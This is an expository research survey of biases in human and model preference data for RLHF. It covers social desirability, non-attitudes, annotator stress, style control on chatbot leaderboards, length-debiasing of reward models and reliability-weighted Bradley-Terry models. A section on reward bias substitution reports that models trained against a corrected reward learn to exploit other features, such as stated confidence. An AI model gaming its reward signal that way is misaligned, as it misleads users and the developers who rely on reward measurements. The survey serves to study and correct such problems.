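Annotators often know that someone is judging them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, reproduces the instructions for people who rated AI answers on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. They had to justify their ratings in detail, and the instructions warned that submissions without enough detail or care would not be accepted. This gave annotators a reason to pick whichever answer was easier to defend. But everyone received the same instructions, so the study can't show what effect they had.

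No published experiment seems to have compared anonymous with observed annotators of AI answers, so the evidence for social desirability bias in preference data comes from surveys on other topics. It is uncertain how well that evidence applies to annotators. The bias may be weaker among them because they judge text that a machine wrote, whereas sensitive surveys ask about people's own conduct, and preferring a rude chatbot is less shameful than admitting to a theft. But it may be stronger because annotators, unlike most survey respondents, depend on a reviewer's approval for their pay.

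### The same bias in language models

Developers now often have a language model make the comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the newly generated answer pairs used to train Tulu 3, a family of openly released models. If the rating model favours respectable answers, models trained on its choices can learn to favour them too.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models directly for 30 biases, using simulated management decisions. They tested for social desirability by comparing public and anonymous answers. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models gave themselves more admirable personality scores when they were told, or could infer, that they were taking a personality test. The average shift was 1.15 human standard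 deviations with positively worded questions and 0.54 with reversed ones, so a tendency to agree may explain part of the effect but not all.

Neither of these works had models label or compare text. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models (about 7 billion parameters each) label tweets that humans had already labelled. The error rates below are for models given plain instructions.

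| Task | Model | Harmful tweets labelled harmless | Harmless tweets labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr rarely labeled a tweet offensive, while Mistral and Qwen labeled more than half of the harmless tweets hateful. Kotte attributes both patterns to social desirability bias, arguing that Zephyr avoids an ugly label and the other two avoid seeming permissive. But an explanation that fits errors in either direction is hard to refute, and models with different thresholds for "hateful" would produce much the same results.

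The results for tweets about abortion fit the interpretation better, because all three models underestimated opposition. Human labels put 67.5% of these tweets against abortion. Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way, Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%, and too many tweets were labelled neutral. These results cover only one topic and 280 tweets. Kotte also tried a prompt that described the model as a labelling function instead of a helpful assistant, which is about as close as a prompt can come to removing the audience. Zephyr's figure barely changed, Qwen's improved to 47.1% and Mistral's worsened to 38.2%. If a wish for approval caused the errors, the prompt should have helped more consistently.

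In Kotte's hate-speech task, Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, which is exactly the true rate, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. The two errors cancelled out. Whatever their cause, errors could also cancel out in preference data. Polite answers could win a plausible share of all comparisons even if annotators over-reward politeness on one kind of question and under-reward it on another.

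### Ratings without a settled opinion

Social desirability bias requires a private preference for the annotator to hold back, and sometimes the annotator has none. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such responses *non-attitudes*. People give them when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant. Later work described *constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

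Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that both are common in preference data. They sorted annotators' responses into four types and looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points.

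| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands a number | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made up on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
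| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

These counts can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the cases were selected for their inconsistency. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content. That criterion led almost directly to their classing all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Such an inconsistency might instead arise because a person scored a greeting by comparison with other replies they had just read.

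The overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain too. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of near-identical PRISM items scored by the same person. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 pairs in their main analysis, but in 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check.

The researchers tested the effect of wording in a second dataset, PluriHarms, where annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It included three pairs of prompts in which the researchers considered both prompts to be the same request in different words. In 71% of 281 cases, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

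The averages are better evidence of distortion than these individual swings. Two prompts about security research received mean ratings of 48 and 49, although 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Annotators moved in both directions, so the effect of the wording resembled random error. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, a 15-point gap that adding annotators would not remove. This gap is distortion only if the two requests are equivalent, and only one researcher judged whether they were. The user ignores alarms in the first prompt and suppresses automatic shutdown in the second, so a careful reader might rate them differently.

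A supplementary survey gives little further support because it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. Its average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that only about 13% of participants (two people) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13 points.

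The 13 points (13.19 in the detailed results) are the gap in mean rating between annotators below and above the median in inconsistency, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. Because the halves are about the same size, dropping the inconsistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap. The majority verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators, with 50 on the scale as the threshold for harmful. The appendix reports 17 reversed prompts when the panels contain only consistent annotators and 11 when they contain only inconsistent ones, but does not show how 18.6% follows from these counts.

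A larger problem is that the filter measures consistency across different prompts on the same theme, not across repeated ratings of the same prompt. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the ratings on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance of random selections from that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the rating. Suppose five prompts on self-harm range from a worried question to a request for explicit instructions. An annotator who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be distinguishing carefully between them, while one who rates them all around 90 may be reacting to the topic. The measure tends to class the first annotator as inconsistent, and that annotator also has the lower average. This could produce part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and harm ratings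 that the researchers treat as a sign of directional bias.

Filtering might therefore remove good judgments along with bad ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say that its effect on reward models is an open question. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explain almost none of the differences in how inconsistent annotators are, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen annotators in advance.

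PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings of single items rather than choices between two answers, and some of the instability would disappear in a comparison. If a good mood adds 30 points to every rating a person gives, their scores for the same greeting will change with their mood from day to day. In a comparison, the same mood would raise both answers equally, so the choice would stay the same. The "Hello" example doesn't show which of two greetings the annotator would have picked, or how reliably.

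Comparisons have a similar problem, since an annotator with no opinion must still pick an answer. Picking at random moves the shares towards 50%, as a low β does. Picking the longer or more respectable answer biases the shares as other distortions do, although there is no underlying value to distort. Constructed preferences are a milder case. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be defensible to train on a weak preference for A when someone chooses A in 75% of contexts. They object when the variation depends on things a system should not learn, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the question, and they recommend repeating or rewording some items to detect this.

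### The annotator's state

An annotator's preferences may also shift with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress leads annotators to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, offer unconditional validation and put off practical advice. They call this kind of bias *rater-state bias*. The stress could come from the comparisons themselves, when prompts describe abuse or suicide, or from other work, such as labelling violent material for safety teams.

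If a fraction f of comparisons takes place under stress, and stress changes an answer's probability of being chosen by δ, the answer's overall win rate changes by fδ. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, so an answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, and its reward rises by 0.12 relative to the alternative. Under the KL-penalised procedure at λ = 4, a system that initially gave both answers equally often would then give the favoured one 62% of the time.

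Stress may affect a whole team at once, which makes it harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their judgments carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The correlation makes the estimate of the average shift much less precise, though it doesn't make the shift itself larger. Colleagues who shift together still agree with one another, so the usual quality checks based on agreement would not catch the problem.

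All of these values are assumptions. Content moderators and safety labellers are documented to have worked under severe strain, with repeated exposure to violent material, high quotas and little support. There is much less public evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and it seldom shows whether they also do safety labelling. No one has shown that stress changed their choices.

The most direct prediction is that annotators' liking for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records that only companies and their contractors hold. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have instead planned a pilot on three versions of Tulu 3, using 200 prompts that range from grief and loneliness to neutral questions. The pilot has no results yet. It could not confirm the prediction anyway, because GPT-4o rather than human annotators supplied the preference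 ratings at the stage it examines. They present it as a test of whether their measures of emotional style work.

Even if strain were shown to shift annotators' ratings, the shift might not be a distortion. Strain may make an annotator a worse judge of what people want, or a better judge of what people in distress want. The definition of underlying value requires full information and care, and it is not obvious that only a calm annotator can meet that requirement.

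### Who rates, and by what instructions

Developers also shape the records before anyone makes a comparison. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Like a survey, it selects people, asks them questions and combines their answers. The result then determines what the system will and won't produce, as in content moderation. They base this description on a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents since 2017.

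They argue that current practice, judged as a survey, falls short in several ways. A survey researcher would say which population the respondents represent and check that the questions measure the intended concept. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example of a question that would fail this check. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer with perfect consistency, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values when they were answering different questions.

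Instructions can also make annotators' reports differ from their preferences. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge disagreements. An annotator who prefers the blunt answer but records the polite one may be following a guideline that asks for politeness. This produces the same gap between the record and the annotator's own standards as social desirability bias, but the developer intended it. A correction that recovered the annotator's private preference would undo the instruction. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose standards the system should follow, and D'Alonzo and colleagues complain that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge.

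Annotators may also misreport deliberately to steer the system. Suppose that 90% of annotators are indifferent between a partisan answer and a neutral one, while the other 10% always choose the partisan answer even though they like it only slightly more. The partisan answer's share of choices rises from 50% to 55%, and the reward model scores it 0.2 higher than the neutral one. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) describes a way to remove most of the incentive to misreport in a different setting. A planner asks people to compare possible allocations of a resource, estimates each person's costs with the Bradley-Terry model, and pays each person according to how the chosen allocation affects everyone else's estimated costs. People then do best when the total cost is lowest, and the most anyone can gain by misreporting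 shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions. The paper applies this to electricity markets, where a household can weigh the inconvenience of running its appliances later against a payment. Annotators who want a chatbot to share their politics have no comparable cost that a developer could estimate and offset with money.

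## Models that add a distortion term

Some distortions go with features that a program can count, such as the length of an answer or the number of bullet points in it. A researcher can then give the distortion d its own term in the Bradley-Terry model, estimate its size from the choices, and leave it out when reporting scores. The model is

log-odds(A over B) = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁Δf₁ + γ₂Δf₂ + …

where s is the score, each Δf is the difference between A and B in one named feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature in people's choices. If γ for length is positive, longer answers win more often than the scores alone would predict.

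Dubois and colleagues published an early version, length-controlled AlpacaEval, in 2024. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system, and a system could raise its win rate by writing longer answers. To correct for this, they included the length difference in a regression and reported the win rate it predicts for answers of equal length. Later that year, *Does style matter?* by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied the idea to human votes on the site. LMSYS controlled for formatting as well as length and called the method *style control*.

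### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks whole chatbots, so s is one number per chatbot. The four features are an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(f(A) − f(B)) / (f(A) + f(B)).

A gap of 20 tokens gives a value of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. A second step rescales these values so that one unit is one standard deviation across all votes. AlpacaEval instead divides the raw length difference by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. With this method, a gap of 20 tokens counts the same whether the answers are long or short.

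A logistic regression then finds the chatbot scores and the γs that together make the recorded votes most probable. It can separate the scores from the γs because the length of a chatbot's answers varies between questions. Suppose chatbot Q's score is 0.2 higher than chatbot P's, and the γ for length is 0.25.

| How much longer P's answer is | Log-odds for P | P's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | −0.20 | 45% |
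| 1 unit | 0.05 | 51% |
| 2 units | 0.30 | 57% |

The rise from row to row gives γ, and the first row gives the difference in scores. If P's answers are usually about one unit longer, P wins 51% of the votes and ranks above Q in an ordinary table. Style control drops the γ terms and reports only the scores, so Q moves ahead. If the length of each chatbot's answers never varied, it would be almost impossible to tell a strong chatbot from a long-winded one using the votes.

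LMSYS published these coefficients for three versions of the regression:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between equally strong chatbots with the same formatting, the one with a one-unit advantage in length wins σ(0.249), or about 56%, of votes. This advantage equals 43 points on the site's rating scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Lists seem to matter much more when the regression omits length, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the regression then attributes some of length's effect to them.

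An advantage of 43 points is enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard where scores are close. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The rankings also depend on which features the regression controls for. Claude 3 Opus ranked 8th with controls only for formatting and 14th with a control only for length.

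LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added to style control the emoji count and a five-step measure of how positive an answer sounds. Style control corrects only for the features it lists, so the scores would still contain the running example's bias towards confidence, except where confident answers also differ in length or formatting.

### Estimates from 2026

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used style control to compare chatbots that AI agents had trained. Ten agents each had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. People then voted between the results, with NVIDIA's own assistant as a reference. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its chatbot and had three more days to improve it before people voted again. The regressions used 795 votes from the first stage and 1,096 from the second.

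| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first stage (95% interval) | RSI Arena, second stage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

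Between two equal chatbots, the one whose answer was one unit longer would win 54% of votes in the first stage and 60% in the second. The interval for the first-stage length effect includes zero. The two estimates are only about 1.7 standard errors apart, so voters' taste for length may not have changed between stages. The Chatbot Arena figure lies within both intervals. The size of a unit also differs slightly between arenas, because it depends on how much the competing answers vary in length.

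Length appears to matter much more in the raw figures. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The length coefficient leaves out most of this advantage because the better chatbots also tended to write longer and more heavily formatted answers. The regression therefore assigns part of the advantage to the chatbots' scores and part to lists and bold text.

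Style control nearly eliminated the gap between the two highest-rated chatbots. NVIDIA's assistant fell from 1,182 points to 1,094, and the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, fell from 1,161 to 1,095. The intervals are wide (990 to 1,200 for NVIDIA's assistant), so the votes are not enough to rank one above the other.

A much larger dataset comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare chatbots. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes on 116 chatbots. Their fullest regression, on the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, includes formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. For each standard deviation of difference, the odds of winning were higher by

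- 8.3% for length (95% interval 5.7% to 10.6%),
- 11.0% for bold text (8.8% to 13.6%),
- 16.8% for variety of vocabulary (14.9% to 18.9%).

An 8.3% rise in the odds takes the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52%, compared with 56% in Chatbot Arena. The two figures are hard to compare because Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the plain difference in tokens, while LMSYS standardises the relative difference. The French regression also spreads the effect across more features.

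The estimate for bold text shows how much this sharing matters. Bold text is associated with 27.0% higher odds when it is the only feature in the regression, 19.0% when four other formatting features are included, and 11.0% when length and language are added too. None of these numbers measures the effect of putting an existing answer in bold. In the full regression, the advantage of bold text is 15.8% in conversations with one question and only 3.1% in longer ones. Perhaps voters rely less on visible structure once they have seen a chatbot handle follow-up questions, as one would expect if structure serves as a cue. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

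With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The site's live leaderboard uses a narrower adjustment called style control. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched it on, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th.

### When readers value length

These changes are improvements only if γ measures a distortion. Readers may prefer a longer answer because it covers more, or a list because it makes things easier to find. Suppose each extra unit of length is worth 0.15 to a fully informed, careful reader, and sways the choice by a further 0.10 that the same reader would reject. The regression estimates γ as 0.25 and removes the full amount. A chatbot that usually writes one unit more than its rivals then loses 43 points, although 26 of them reflect the real value of its longer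 answers.

The coefficient can also include the effect of something the regression leaves out. LMSYS gives the example of a chatbot that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes the answer longer and also more likely to be right. The regression doesn't measure correctness.

Some of the 2026 results suggest that length does have value. On Compar:IA, a standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred among shorter-than-median answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. We would expect this if short answers often leave out something the reader needs and long ones rarely do. Part of the difference comes from the units, though, because a 200-token gap is far more noticeable between two short answers than between two long ones.

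RSI Arena includes an accidental test of whether style control fully corrects for length. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gave very short answers in the first stage, with a median of 61 tokens, and came last even after style control. In the second stage its median was 508 tokens, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's assistant to 35 below. If the adjustment removed the whole effect of length, writing more could not alone have produced this gain. Either the longer answers were better, or a single coefficient corrects too little for answers as short as 61 tokens. The agent also had three days to improve other things, and another agent's chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length.

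Zilinskas and colleagues tested the objection more directly. If style control mostly removes bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better than the raw one with tests that don't use human votes. They compared the rankings on seven such tests, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These are the rank correlations for four of the seven:

| Test | Chatbots in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Full adjustment |
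|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. The samples are small, and every interval for the change from formatting control includes zero, so that adjustment may not really lower the correlation. But the results don't show that it brings the ranking closer to capability either. The full adjustment is probably harder to justify, because varied vocabulary is less clearly decoration than bold text is.

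This test also has limits. Science and programming scores leave out much of what people want from an answer, such as a clear explanation. The comparison with the Epoch index omits GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which had the most striking changes on the live site, because the researchers found no matching entries for them.

A better experiment would show people the same content with and without formatting, or at different lengths. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them two years later. Such a trial would measure how much formatting sways votes, but choices alone can't show whether a voter who picks the version with headings has made a mistake.

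The adjusted score therefore estimates which chatbot would win if both answers matched in the listed features. People who want to know which one wins with its answers as written need the raw score. In the second stage of RSI Arena, the adjusted ratings of Astra's chatbot and NVIDIA's assistant were nearly equal again, at 1,061 and 1,054. Yet in an extra round of 65 direct contests, some with web search, NVIDIA's assistant won 39 and Astra's chatbot won 18. The adjusted score also does not predict what would happen if a developer told a chatbot to write less, because cutting an answer also changes what it says. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right because neither measures underlying value.

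### Reward models with a separate length score

The same idea is harder to apply when training a reward model. A leaderboard has one score per chatbot, but a reward model computes a score from the text of each answer, which also determines the answer's length. The score can therefore include any share of the length effect, with the distortion term accounting for the rest, without changing any prediction. Developers need an extra rule to separate the length effect from the score.

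*ODIN* (2024) has the reward model produce two scores, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to people's choices while pushing the length score to follow length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with length. The developer then discards the length score and trains the system on the quality score, a step that *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also describes. In *ODIN*'s experiments, this gave better answers at a given length under two reinforcement learning algorithms.

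The rule that scores must not correlate with length can cause errors when quality itself correlates with length. Suppose quality and length are both measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.3. A perfect quality score would break the rule, and removing the correlation leaves quality minus 0.3 times length. If one answer is 0.5 units better than its rival and 2 units longer, its adjusted advantage is 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, so the better answer gets the lower score.

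*One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that other researchers have found this kind of overcorrection in existing methods. It aims only to stop length from affecting the scores of equally correct answers, so longer answers may still score higher in general. Researchers can test this in mathematics, because they can shorten or pad a solution without changing whether it is correct. The approach avoids penalizing useful detail, but it is hard to extend to advice or explanations, where researchers can't hold correctness fixed as easily.

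*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) drops the assumption, common in earlier corrections, that each extra token adds the same amount to the reward. Its method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model without correcting for length. A small second model then learns how reward varies with length, which may follow a curve, and the last stage uses that curve to separate length from reward. This should suit a pattern like Compar:IA's, where extra length matters most in short answers. But a curve that fits the relation closely will also fit any part of it that exists because longer answers have better content.

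*CoLD* (2025) combines the two approaches for models that score individual steps of a mathematical solution. It subtracts a fixed length penalty and a learned estimate of the bias from wordy phrasing from each step's score. It includes the fixed penalty because the learned estimate can become unreliable on steps much longer than those in its training data. Training discourages the estimate from using the step's meaning, so that the correction doesn't remove credit for the step's merit.

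Identifying the annotator behind each choice solves only part of the problem. Ferrara and colleagues give each annotator a separate bias term. Suppose three annotators add 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the log-odds of answers with Markdown formatting. Their average bias is 0.5, and they differ from it by −0.3, 0 and 0.3. A model without annotator identities can't represent these differences, so they can be attributed to individual annotators. But the shared 0.5 depends only on the text, so the reward can include it as if it reflected the quality of the answer.

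### Measuring what a reward model has learned

A regression can also serve as a check on a finished reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one from before and one from after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were wanted, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers called the other 17 "spoilers", among them eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

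reward = a constant for the prompt + the sum of the weights of the features present.

Before this training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text whose other features were the same. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquence still raised an answer's score about 40% as much as harmlessness did.

These weights describe the reward model's scores, whereas Sharma and colleagues' similar regression described people's choices. The distinction matters because, in 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. Some of those human choices may be mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human one in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as people did both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the opposite way both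 times.

Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning the same. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made the chosen answer sound less positive, the odds of a new disagreement were 13% higher. This test is closer to a controlled experiment than the regression, because the tone changes while the content stays roughly the same.

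A developer could subtract the weight of each spoiler from the reward, as style control drops γ. Revel and colleagues instead suggest labelling training data so that spoilers are balanced across the wanted features. Both remedies depend on researchers deciding which features are wanted, and many readers would count eloquence as part of a good answer. The labels are also unreliable, since some change when a different language model assigns them.

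### Training can move the bias elsewhere

Dropping γ on a leaderboard changes the models' scores but not their answers. During training, however, the model adapts to the corrected reward and may learn to exploit another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small Llama model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and compared training with no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one.

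| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the changes in both. This likely happened because hedging takes words, and a model trained to be brief drops hedges first. Anyone worried about confidence as a cue would find the correction worse than the length bias. However, the penalty was a fixed amount, set without estimating how much the reward model overvalued length, so it may have been too strong.

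Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss the side effects of a correction. Under the KL-penalised procedure, these depend on which features go together in the system's existing answers. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed, and the correction lowers the reward by 1 for each standard deviation of length. At λ = 1, average confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations if the two features' correlation is −0.3 and falls by 0.3 if it is 0.3. The reward model and its test data are identical in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer.

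They also re-tested a published method that fits a curve to length and subtracts it from the reward. Across a whole test set, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers. These opposite errors were not visible in the overall figure, but they matter because training depends on comparisons between answers to the same question.

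Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without adding another. For twelve of them, researchers measured an improvement after training or selection but did not report what happened to the other unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or best-of-N selection with the corrected reward, from at least two starting systems, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy. A system could still exploit a feature that nobody measured.

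## Models that vary how much each comparison is trusted

A distortion term corrects only for features that someone has named and measured. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposed a correction that doesn't need a list of features. They adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match what that annotator values. In the notation used so far, each comparison i gets its own rationality parameter:

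log-odds(A over B) = βᵢ[u(A) − u(B)].

β is near 1 for comparisons the annotator could judge easily and near 0 for those where the annotator mostly had to guess. Ordinary reward-model training uses the same β for every comparison.

The developer has to estimate βᵢ from something other than the choice itself. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write that the earlier method used signs of difficulty, such as clicks, time spent, or a model's prediction of how hard the comparison is. These signs can be ambiguous. An annotator who takes a long time may be struggling or checking the facts, and the two cases call for opposite changes to β.

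### What a lower β can and cannot correct

In the running example, the accurate answer A is better than the confident answer B by 1 unit. Suppose B's error is so hard to find that β = 0.2. A then wins only σ(0.2) = 55% of comparisons. A reward model that assumes β = 1 takes the log-odds of that win rate, 0.2, as the difference in value, so it scores the two answers as almost equally good. A reward model given the correct β divides the log-odds by β and recovers the true difference of 1.

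Near-even votes carry little information, so estimating the difference with the same precision takes about 20 times as many comparisons at β = 0.2 as at β = 1. A wrong β also distorts the estimate. For example, if annotators judge the pair well (β = 1) and A wins 73% of comparisons, assuming β = 0.2 inflates the estimated difference from 1 to 5.

The correction fails when a distortion has put the worse answer ahead. Suppose A is better, but a distortion adds 1.5 to B's log-odds. A then wins 38% of comparisons, and a reward model that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of −0.5. A positive β can change the size of a difference but not its sign, so assuming β = 0.2 leaves B wrongly ahead and makes its lead five times as large, at 2.5.

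The result can improve if the reward model also learns from comparisons that annotators could judge well. Suppose some other pairs have the same features as A and B but concern familiar facts, so the accurate answer wins 73% of the time. The table gives the single difference that best fits all the comparisons, where the true difference is 1.

| Comparisons in the data | β = 1 for all | β = 0.2 for the hard ones |
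|---|---|---|
| Hard ones only | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Three hard ones for each easy one | −0.14 | 0.58 |
| One hard one for each easy one | 0.22 | 0.84 |

When two answers have equal scores, a comparison with β = 0.2 pushes the scores apart a fifth as strongly as one with β = 1. The easy comparisons therefore determine most of the result, even when they are a minority. But this depends on the reward model treating both kinds of pair alike. A large reward model may be able to detect from the question that the facts are obscure, and learn to reward accuracy on familiar topics and confidence on obscure ones. The value for obscure topics would then return to −2.5.

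Singhal and colleagues tested their adjustment in a setting where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback. They report that the resulting reward models give more weight to factuality than models trained with existing methods.

The noisy-impression model from the discussion of hard-to-judge features shows how this could happen. With a noise variance of 0.25, the weights in annotators' log-odds are 0.78 for accuracy and 0.06 for confidence. With a variance of 3, both are 0.23. If half the comparisons are of each kind and training assumes β = 1 throughout, the reward model learns roughly the average, and confidence counts about 29% as much as accuracy. Setting β to 0.78 for the clear comparisons and 0.23 for the noisy ones reduces this to about 16%. Both percentages are approximations for pairs close in value. So even knowing exactly how reliable each comparison is only about halves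 the undeserved weight on confidence, and it would not help at all if every comparison were equally noisy.

Singhal and colleagues' finding is about what a reward model scores highly. Horter and colleagues say it does not show whether such adjustments reduce the effects of cognitive bias, the question they studied themselves.

### Setting β with a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment. In an example Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most then said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible because every bank teller active in the movement is also a bank teller.

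Horter and colleagues have a language model read the question, both answers and the recorded choice, and estimate the probability D that the choice reflects a bias of this kind. They then set

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

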